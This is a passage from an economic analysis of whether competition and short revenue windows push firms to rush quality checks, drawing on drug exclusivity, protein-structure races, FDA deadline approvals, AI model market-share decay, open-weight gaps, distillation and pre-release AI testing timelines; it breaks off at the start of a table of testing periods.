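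### Hurrying, waiting and running trials in parallel

The best-supported finding is that companies respond to shorter exclusivity by dropping projects. In Gaessler and Wagner's study, when a project lost years of protection, the company usually stopped it before the next stage of trials. The evidence that companies change the speed or order of their trials is much weaker, because most studies count the trials that companies start or finish and don't measure how long those trials take.

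The little evidence on speed doesn't suggest that weaker protection makes companies hurry. Gaessler and Wagner cite earlier work by Stefan Wagner and Simon Wakeman, who found that drug development became faster and more likely to succeed once a company knew it would get its patent. Companies may have been holding back until they were sure of their protection. The regulator sets the required trials, as it did in the cancer study, so we can't learn from these laws how much a company would test if it were free to choose.

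The Inflation Reduction Act should make companies less eager to rush a drug to its first approval. Suppose a pill could go on sale today, earn $1 billion a year and keep its patent for another 14 years. Without the law, a year's delay would cost about $950 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the law halves the drug's revenue starting nine years after approval, a delayed drug still gets nine years at full price and loses a year at the lower price. The delay then costs about $750 million.

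#### Running trials in parallel

A company could also respond by testing a drug for several diseases at once, so that later uses reach the market before the price falls. But this was already attractive before the law. Suppose a second use would earn a profit of $100 million a year, or half that after year nine, and the patent lasts until year 14. Ignoring discounting, the law changes its total profit as follows:

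| When the second use wins approval | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3, after parallel trials | $1.1 billion | $850 million |
| Year 7, after later trials | $700 million | $450 million |

Approval four years sooner is worth $400 million with or without the law, so the law gives the company no new reason to run the trials in parallel. The law reduces the value of the second use by $250 million whether or not the trials run in parallel. If the trials cost $500 million, a company that discovered the second use too late for parallel trials would go ahead without the law but drop the project with it.

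NPC's data can't show whether companies started running more trials in parallel, because the data include only drugs that were eventually approved and combine trials from before and after each drug's first approval.

#### Holding back a first approval

Because the first approval starts the clock for every use, a company might hold back a drug that is ready for a small group of patients until it is also ready for a larger one. Suppose a pill could be approved now for late-stage cancer, which would bring in $100 million a year, and in three years for early-stage cancer, which would bring in $1 billion a year. As before, the patent has 14 years left and the law halves revenue nine years after the first approval.

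At a discount rate of 10 percent, the company's revenue is worth about $4.97 billion if it launches the drug now and about $5.31 billion if it waits three years and launches both uses together. Waiting is worth more because the company trades three years of small sales for three more years of large sales at full price. Late-stage patients would wait three years for a drug that had already passed its trials.

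This works only if the first use is small. In the example, waiting is more profitable if the late-stage cancer use is worth less than about $270 million a year. If the law reduced revenue by only a quarter, which is plausible for a drug with many customers outside Medicare, the limit would be about $120 million. A company that waits also risks a rival launching first or the larger trial failing.

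Companies therefore have an incentive to hold back some drugs, but no one appears to have published measurements of how often they do. Counting trials wouldn't show this, because a company holding back a drug would still be running the trial for the larger use while it waited.

Congress has already weakened this incentive for rare diseases. The original law exempted a drug from negotiation only if its approved uses were all for a single rare disease, so adding a second disease could end the exemption. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases, starting with 2028 prices. If such a drug later wins approval for a common disease, its countdown to negotiation starts at that approval, so its maker no longer loses time at full price by getting the drug approved for rare diseases first.

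## Does haste lower quality? Protein structures and drug reviews

Studies of drug exclusivity show which projects companies start, keep or drop, but not whether companies do worse work when they hurry. Legal scholars have long worried that inventors who race to the patent office refine their inventions less, but Jotwell notes that it has been hard to measure whether competition lowers quality. To test this, a researcher needs many similar projects, a record of how long each took, and a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the project's importance.

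Structural biology comes close to meeting these conditions. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and most journals require them to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public database. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this database to test whether scientists who race to publish first produce worse work.

### Measuring a race between laboratories

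Most structural biologists use X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and build a model of the protein's atoms that fits the pattern the X-rays produce. A scientist who spends longer improving the crystal or refining the model can usually get a more accurate structure, but another team may publish first, as in the models of preemption.

Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most rivals and therefore the most hurried work. They studied the first structure released for each of 20,434 proteins.

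| Concept | Measure |
|---|---|
| Importance | Predicted citations in the first three years, based on what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it |
| Competition | Whether a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public |
| Speed | Time from collecting the X-ray data to uploading the structure |
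| Quality | A combined score for the detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back as a check, and the share of the protein chain with implausible angles |

The quality scores are the best part of this design. The database calculates or checks them itself, so scientists can't inflate them, and they measure how well a team did the work, not how interesting the protein is. The other measures are rougher. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, and the measure of speed leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which is often the slowest step.

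### Laboratories with less reason to race

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Scientists raced each other to solve about 6 percent of the less important proteins, and the rate was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists also solved the more important proteins sooner, but the structures they produced were worse.

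The difficulty of working on important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared proteins studied by the same scientist, so it doesn't arise just because careless scientists choose important proteins.

Their strongest check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and they published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If important proteins were just harder to work on, quality should have fallen with importance by the same amount in both groups.

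| Change from a less important to a more important protein | Other laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

Hill and Stein treat the last column as the effect of competition. That estimate could be too low, because the genomics groups may also have raced a little. It could also be wrong in either direction if the important proteins they chose were unusually easy or hard. The two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality on the least important proteins, which suggests that the genomics groups were not just more skilled.

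The genomics groups also took an average of only 0.6 years from collecting X-ray data to uploading a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other groups, partly because they rarely wrote a paper and their proteins were smaller. A short project is therefore not necessarily careless. Similarly, an AI developer with a well-rehearsed set of tests could finish sooner than a rival and learn just as much.

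#### A weaker test of competition

In a more direct but less conclusive comparison, structures that ended in a race took about five months less than the others, but their quality was not detectably different. Hill and Stein attribute the lack of a detectable difference to noise, since scientists respond to the threat of a rival and most threats never become a recorded race.

To get around the problem, they used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Work on human proteins was 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race. This extra competition was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality.

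This method assumes that human proteins have worse structures only because of competition. Noise should also have shrunk the estimated effects on speed and quality by the same proportion, but the new method made the speed estimate 12 times as large and the quality estimate almost 400 times as large, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the change. For example, two teams may be more likely to finish together when a protein is easy, which would make races look fast and hide some of the damage to quality. The comparison with genomics groups is more convincing because it doesn't depend on identifying individual races.

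### What scientists would cut

Hill and Stein couldn't tell from a worse structure which part of the work had suffered, so they ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project, and the rest read that probably nobody was.

Researchers with a likely rival said they expected to finish in 11 months, while the others expected to take 17. Both groups also chose from a list of six things they might do before submitting the paper, such as repeating key experiments, reviewing their computer code and proofreading. The average score on this list was only 3.4 percent lower for researchers with a likely rival, but their scores for repeating the main experiments and running additional ones were 5 to 10 percent lower.

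This survey is the closest evidence here on whether competition makes people test a given product less. The scientists planned to save about a third of their time while dropping very few checks, perhaps by working longer hours or putting other projects aside. But someone who says yes to a code review could still do it in an afternoon instead of a week, and the list of checks would not record the difference. Scientists may also be reluctant to admit that they would skip a check, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey.

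The results were similar outside structural biology. Hill and Stein received 8,237 responses from a larger survey that included nine other fields, from immunology to social psychology. In every field, scientists expected to finish sooner when they had a likely rival, and in nearly every field they planned slightly fewer checks.

### How much the loser of a race gives up

The pressure to hurry depends on how much better it is to finish first. Hill and Stein measured this in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), using 1,611 races in which both teams had uploaded their protein structures before either became public. Because both projects were already complete, the difference in their success mostly reflects which appeared first.

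The second paper received 21 percent fewer citations than the first, which gave it 44 percent of the pair's total. It was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top ten journal, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. The two papers therefore shared the rewards far more evenly than in the many models of research races that assume a winner-take-all prize.

Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory got 65 percent of the citations when it beat an obscure one, and 54 percent when it lost. An AI developer with a strong brand and many existing customers may likewise lose little by releasing second, although citations are only a loose guide to sales.

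Scientists greatly overestimate the danger. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, Hill and Stein compared their expectations with what had happened in the database:

| | Scientists' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after the paper is submitted | 27% | 3% |
| Citations lost if that happens | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the two rows gives an expected loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations using the scientists' estimates, but less than 1 percent using the data. The comparison leaves out lasting damage to a career. Scientists who lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34 percent fewer. Even so, much of the hurry may come from an exaggerated fear of losing. If AI developers make the same mistake, they could cut testing to avoid a small loss.

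### Who pays for a rushed structure

A scientist who rushes gets most of the benefit but leaves most of the harm to others. A rough structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but designing a drug usually requires more detail. About 35 percent of structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a common standard for the detail that drug design needs.

Hill and Stein estimate that later structures of the same proteins, produced by other scientists, closed about 75 percent of the quality gap. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear and usually required growing a new crystal and starting again. Assuming a structure costs about $120,000, they put the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. Other assumptions about the price of a structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

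The upper figures count every repeated structure, including those that were no better than the original. Even the lower figures may include work that scientists would have done anyway as their equipment improved. The range is therefore a better estimate of the cost of redoing structures than of how much of that cost was due to haste.

The field once had an informal remedy for haste. When a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left that protein alone, so the team could take its time over the rest of the work. This exclusivity began before the team had finished the structure and had no fixed end. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals have since tried to reduce the reward for finishing first by promising to judge a paper on its merits even if a rival has just published the same result.

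#### From proteins to AI models

Like these scientists, an AI developer does the work itself, decides when the result is good enough, and often doesn't know how close its rivals are. The finding that the most valuable projects attract the most hurried work is worrying for AI, since the most capable models may be both the most valuable and the most dangerous.

But the study is about rivalry, not how long returns last. Credit for a discovery doesn't run out after a few months, so the results can't show what would happen if it did. The study also measures quality as accuracy, which other scientists can check in the database. Customers may never notice weak safety testing, so a developer in a hurry might cut that first. However, a developer may also have more reason to be careful, because a company can face lawsuits and lose customers after a bad release, while a scientist is rarely penalized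 for a poor-quality structure.

Hill and Stein mention one case of a company making a mistake while testing its own product. AstraZeneca accidentally gave some participants in its COVID-19 vaccine trial half a dose, and Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure was probably the cause. Scientists said the error reduced their confidence in the results, and correcting it would have required new participants. This is a single case, and the company faced an emergency as well as competitors.

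### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A regulator can run short of time even though it isn't competing to sell a product. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their drugs, and the agency has agreed to targets for how quickly it decides. By 2008, it promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

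Faster reviews don't have to be worse, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. The concern is with reviews where the deadline is close and the reviewers still have questions. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times.

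#### The dispute over the numbers

The FDA immediately objected that it couldn't reproduce the results and that its own data differed substantially, as Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are few and possibly unusual, which makes them a poor comparison group.

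Carpenter later published a correction. He accepted that the original study contained mistakes the FDA had identified, but said the agency's records had errors too and that the conclusion still held, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 88 drugs won approval near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15 percent of them, or about 13, later had severe safety problems. With so few drugs, reclassifying even a few could noticeably change the result.

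The cause of the difference is still uncertain after correcting the data. Reviewers can approve a clearly good drug early, so the drugs left until the last weeks may include more doubtful ones. Those drugs would have more safety problems even if nobody rushed. This explanation is weaker for the comparison with drugs that missed their deadlines, because reviewers presumably had doubts about many of those too and took longer to resolve them.

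In a later study, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that FDA approvals pile up before deadlines and that drugs approved then have higher rates of withdrawals, severe safety warnings and safety alerts. The second study is not fully independent of the first, because Carpenter led both and both used FDA approvals. Together they make a link between deadlines and safety problems fairly credible, but they are weaker evidence that rushing caused the harm.

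Patients suffer most of the harm when the FDA approves a dangerous drug. The agency may lose public trust, and the manufacturer may lose sales and face lawsuits. But a missed deadline is visible immediately, while a side effect that reviewers missed may take years to appear and be hard to trace to a hurried review. AI developers face a similar imbalance when they choose between launching late and skipping a test.

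By the time an FDA reviewer faces a deadline, the company has finished its trials, so the deadline can't shorten them. The drug studies are therefore more relevant to how carefully a developer's staff examine test results before approving a release than to how many tests they run. A developer can also move its own launch date, whereas FDA reviewers work to a target the agency has promised to meet.

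### Approvals in December

People also hurry to meet deadlines that nobody has imposed. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, even without explicit quotas or a financial year that ends then. Together, regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea granted 18.64 percent of their approvals in December, compared with the roughly 8.5 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly.

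Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The increase was greatest for the drugs regulators rushed most. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers want to finish pending reviews before a natural break in the calendar, so they approve more drugs and examine them less carefully.

Companies might cause some of the December surge by timing their applications to suit their own financial years. This is less likely to explain the surges before holidays, because those follow each country's calendar, while large drug companies sell the same products worldwide. Drugs approved in busy periods may still differ from the others in ways that affect their safety. But this comparison is more persuasive than the one based on FDA deadlines, because a drug's risks have no obvious connection to whether its review ends before or after a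 holiday.

Patients again bear most of the harm, but here the pressure to hurry comes from habit. An AI developer could rush its testing in the same way to meet a launch planned for the end of a quarter or the week of a conference, even if no rival is close and its models earn money for years. Hurried testing before a launch therefore does not by itself show that competition or a short appropriability window caused the hurry.

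The remedies would also differ. A developer hurrying because of a short window loses money by slowing down, while one hurrying to meet an arbitrary date can often move the date at little cost. For drugs, Cohen and colleagues propose either spreading approvals more evenly or putting some approvals from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before they become final. Similarly, a developer could have a second team recheck the test results for any model that its staff approved in the last few days before a planned launch.

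## How quickly AI models lose revenue to rivals

If competition makes AI developers hurry, the pressure should depend on how quickly rivals take their revenue. The 12-week halving time in the earlier examples comes from one marketplace and describes a single model version's share of sales. The version's revenue in dollars and its developer's lead over rivals decline more slowly.

### What the marketplace data measure

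Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from nearly every major AI company. Its customers mostly build software on top of these models and can switch models by changing one line of code. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) each model processes. The researchers reconstructed weekly token counts, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages, and multiplied them by list prices to estimate revenue. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

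The researchers count a version as frontier if its measured ability is in the top 10 percent of the versions on sale in the week it first appears. They measure its decline from its fourth week because customers take a few weeks to adopt a new version. Twelve weeks after that point, the median frontier version had lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and about 96 percent after a year. Other reasonable definitions of "frontier" give halving times of 10 to 14 weeks.

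Models lose revenue because customers switch to newer, better ones. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss, since developers rarely change a version's price. GPT-4o's share of OpenRouter's revenue rose to 18 percent, then fell below 1 percent within a year of its launch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was more than 80 percent in early 2025 and fell by three quarters within four weeks, just after Anthropic released its successor.

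### Who takes the lost share

The effect of a rival release is hard to isolate because rivals release a comparable version more than once every two weeks. In the few four-week periods without a comparable release, a version's share still fell by about 21 percent, almost as much as the 23 percent after a release. This may be because customers were still moving to versions that had come out earlier.

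Zhang and colleagues instead looked at which versions gained customers. They assume that customers like a version as much as before if it has been on sale for at least 26 weeks at an unchanged price, because what it can do hasn't changed. If the combined share of these old versions falls by 5 percent in a week, they infer that the alternatives improved enough to reduce any unchanged version's share by 5 percent. They divide that loss among the versions that gained customers, then add up the weekly results over a year.

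For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from other developers took about 84 percent of the lost share. Newer versions from the same developer took 14 percent. With so few versions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rivals' part is 63 to 112 percent. (It can exceed 100 percent because other changes can increase a version's share.)

The split also depends on the method. Assuming that customers prefer to stay with a developer they already use lowers the estimate for rivals slightly, to 79 percent, but raises the estimate for the developer's own newer versions to 36 percent. Customers who move to those newer versions still pay the developer. Using only versions at least a year old for comparison lowers the estimate for rivals to 53 percent, but no such versions existed in the first year of the data.

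The decline comes mostly from individual applications replacing one model with another. Zhang and colleagues tracked 277 applications that buy through OpenRouter. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within about a week of appearing there.

### Revenue in dollars

The median frontier version still on sale at the end of its first year was earning only 8 percent less than in its fourth week, because OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. If frontier versions are instead defined as the top 10 percent of each week's new arrivals, the fall is 39 percent.

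OpenRouter's revenue has also grown faster than that of the largest AI developers. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent in a year. That is still a steep decline, but it would leave the version with five to eight times as much revenue as a 96 percent decline would.

### Programming and translation

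Versions also lose customers at very different speeds depending on what people use them for. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, including these:

| Use | Share of sorted tokens | Time for a frontier version's share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
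| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |

The halving times here are for a version's share of tokens, not its revenue. Programming lowers the overall halving time because it accounts for half the tokens. Programming customers are also the most sensitive to a model's ability, probably because a coding tool is of little use when its model makes mistakes.

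Translation customers keep adopting a model version for most of its first year. This hides any early losses, so the version's true rate of decline in translation is probably above zero. Even so, old models last much longer in translation than in programming. In 2026, versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of translation tokens but only 0.2 percent of programming tokens. A developer that mainly sells coding tools therefore has a much shorter appropriability window than one that mainly sells translation, even if both release the same model.

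### Customers who switch easily

OpenRouter's customers switch models more easily than most. Its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts, which have to check that a new model works with their systems before they switch.

The data also leave out the developers' own consumer apps. A developer usually makes its newest version the default in its app on the day of release, so the old version may lose users faster there than on OpenRouter. But those users move to the developer's new version and keep their subscriptions. For a developer with a popular app or many long contracts, the 12-week figure therefore probably overstates how quickly rivals take its revenue.

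### Which window matters when a developer considers a delay

The study contains several measures that could describe a developer's window:

| What declines | How fast |
|---|---|
| A frontier version's share of marketplace revenue | Halves in 12 weeks |
| The same version's revenue in dollars | Falls 8% in a year on OpenRouter, or 67–78% if the market grows like the largest developers |
| A leading developer's market share if it stops releasing and rivals don't | Halves in about 4 months |
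| A developer's lead in ability after a strong release | Halves in 12 to 17 months |

The third row comes from the researchers' model of demand, for a developer with 27 percent of the market. At that rate, a four-week pause would leave its share about 15 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Only half of customers' response to a new alternative happens in the first five and a half weeks, so the loss during the pause itself would be smaller, but some of it would continue after the developer released its new version.

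Zhang and colleagues found 47 occasions when a release greatly improved its developer's position in measured ability relative to the five leading developers. The average gain was 0.51 standard deviations, or about six months of progress at the frontier. It shrank to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. They estimate that these leads fade at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, but the estimates are imprecise. One has a 90 percent interval of 0.17 to 1.42, and another is consistent with no fading at all.

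If one version is late but the next arrives on schedule, sales of the old version offset part of the loss. The 12-week figure matters here mainly as a measure of how quickly the old version loses customers while the new one is delayed.

If testing also delays research, every later version arrives four weeks late too. The developer then gives up about a sixth of a typical lead and could have a market share about 15 percent lower for as long as it stays behind. Tests that use the same staff and computers as the next training run can therefore reduce revenue far more than tests of the same length that don't.

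### A game of release dates

Zhang and colleagues also used their estimates to model how often competing developers would release new versions. In their game, two identical developers each decide every month whether to keep selling their current version or release one at the frontier of ability. Each release has a fixed cost, as in their simpler model, but the developers can now react to each other.

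In this game, a developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations (about three and a half months of progress) ahead of equal rivals raises its market share from 27 to 46 percent. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 percent. The developers therefore take turns leading and never release in the same month.

The next table compares them with a cartel, which maximizes the developers' joint profit, and a social planner, who also counts the benefit to customers. The planner's figures are ranges because they depend on how sensitive customers are to price.

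| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's yearly revenue | Competing developers | Cartel | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 4 | 3 | 6–12 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3–4 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.4–4 |

*Releases per developer per year.*

When releases cost 1 to 3 percent of the market's revenue, the game has no stable outcome of this kind, because each developer's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's.

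The competing developers release more often than the cartel because some of their gains come from taking each other's customers. The planner releases more often still, because customers gain more from a better model than developers can charge them for. Taken at face value, this means competing developers release too slowly.

But the planner ignores any harm to the public. Suppose a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's revenue and causes expected harm worth another 3.4 percent. A planner who counted that harm would put the total cost at 4 percent and release three or four times a year, while the competing developers would still release four times. With greater harm, the planner would release less often than the developers. The game therefore can't show that faster releases are better for society when models may be dangerous. Like the simpler model, it doesn't let developers choose to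 test less.

The real market resembles the game in one way. Anthropic, which earned the most on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, released its frontier models a median of one week after a rival's release. But there were only eight such releases, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Customers can also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first matched the ability of today's best open model.

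The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had been an average of four months behind on this index since January. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap was about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent and larger gaps for particular abilities.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap by giving models 70 short tasks and having them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has separately tested GLM-5.2, a leading open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

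| Ability | Open model | Months behind | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
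| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

AISI's overall estimate of the gap, 4 to 7 months, is smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of the newer range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

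Open models may be further behind than some of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, without improving much at anything else. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that open models can look strong while generalizing less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but AISI's finding of a larger gap on long attacks is consistent with his view. AISI treats that finding as weaker evidence because the tests used few simulated networks.

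The size of the gap depends on the ability being tested. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third on a general index at release (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest closed models in cybersecurity. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to an excerpt in the comments on *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

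#### Matching a model and taking its customers

Open models match the capability of a closed frontier version four to seven months after its release. By then, the closed version has typically lost about half of its early market share or more. Most of the early loss must therefore go to other closed models or to less capable open models.

Price could explain some of those losses. In AISI's tests, a long attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices.

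Closed developers could lose share to open models faster if open models get closer to the frontier. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in ability roughly halved over their main sample, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In their model, if every closed developer stopped improving while open models kept advancing, a closed developer's share would have halved in about 16 months at the old gap and about eight months at the new one.

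Taboga argues that customers often buy a service, not just a model, so closed developers can keep them through contracts, better applications and reliable computing capacity. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. In the days around Kimi K3's release, futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by 1.8 and 5 percent, while shares in two other Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), fell by 17 and 35 percent. Investors may have expected Kimi K3 to hurt its closest competitors more than the American leaders. But the US–Iran war and a fall in semiconductor stocks also affected markets that week, so the price changes are weak evidence of this.

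### Distillation, a loss that begins at release

Outside companies normally can't train on a model's outputs until it is on sale. If a developer tests for another month, it therefore delays both its sales and the loss of revenue to rivals that train on those outputs, just as it would if the time rivals need to catch up were counted from launch.

Delaying a release doesn't stop competitors from distilling the developer's previous version, which is usually still on sale. Rivals can also start learning from a new model before its release if the developer announces what it can do. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). They had little public information about how OpenAI's model worked, but they knew such a model was possible.

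#### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DSHR's Blog puts the totals at over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies were targeting Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using tools. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) cites a major distillation incident that OpenAI reported the same year.

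Companies outside China also use distillation. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its model Grok.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much those companies learned. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused Moonshot, and suggests that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity. A distiller can copy only what appears in the other model's outputs, and Anthropic's safeguards block many cybersecurity requests. But Moonshot may also have just put less effort into cybersecurity, which could explain the weak results without distillation.

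#### How much ability distillation transfers

The clearest example involves DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek used its outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
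| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model came close to R1 in mathematics but was further behind in science, and the smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on the harder mathematics test. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's performance on some tests without transferring all of its abilities.

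Distillation also doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. That would narrow the gap between companies with very different resources but probably not close it, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

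The estimate is weak because the savings varied greatly between tests and some of the evidence measures model or training data size instead of computing power. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. A company usually still has to train its model by trial and error to develop strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Taboga considers the cost and effectiveness of distillation unresolved.

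DSHR's Blog is more pessimistic about whether the leaders can protect themselves. A competitor that already has a good model needs to copy only the abilities it lacks, and it can spread its requests across many accounts and several source models to avoid detection.

#### What the original developer loses

Sen and colleagues consider a theoretical market in which a developer already sells an AI model and a competitor pays for that model's outputs, trains its own model on them and then chooses a price. The copy is always worse than the original, but it can still win customers who care less about quality.

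Suppose customers value each unit of quality at somewhere between $0 and $1, with every amount equally common. Half of them would buy a model with quality 10 that costs $5. If a competitor offers a distilled copy with quality 7 for $3, a third of all customers buy the original and about a quarter buy the copy. Distillation reduces the original developer's return by taking a third of its customers, but many customers gain, and more people now use one of the models.

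In the economic model, a large enough penalty stops distillation if the developer can detect it, though less competition may then raise prices for customers. If detection is unreliable, the developer can distill its own model into a cheaper version and undercut a rival's copy. A developer could also sell its best model only to selected customers, which would make the model harder to copy but sacrifice many of the sales the developer was trying to protect.

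## How long AI models are tested before release

A developer whose model loses customers within weeks has a reason to release quickly, but it could do so without testing less. Published testing periods are the most direct evidence of what developers do. Nearly all of them cover testing by outside evaluators, because developers seldom disclose how long their own staff spend on tests.

"Testing period" can mean the time between first access and launch, how long an evaluator could use the model, or how long the evaluator spent testing it. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. METR's evaluation took three of those weeks, and it shared preliminary results six days before the launch.

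### Outside access since 2023

Most of the testing periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that its author drafted with an AI model and then spot-checked. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, and those for GPT-5.5 come from SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models' knowledge of dangerous biology. A dash marks a missing figure.

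| Release | Outside tester | First access to launch | Length of access | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Up to 7 months | – | – |
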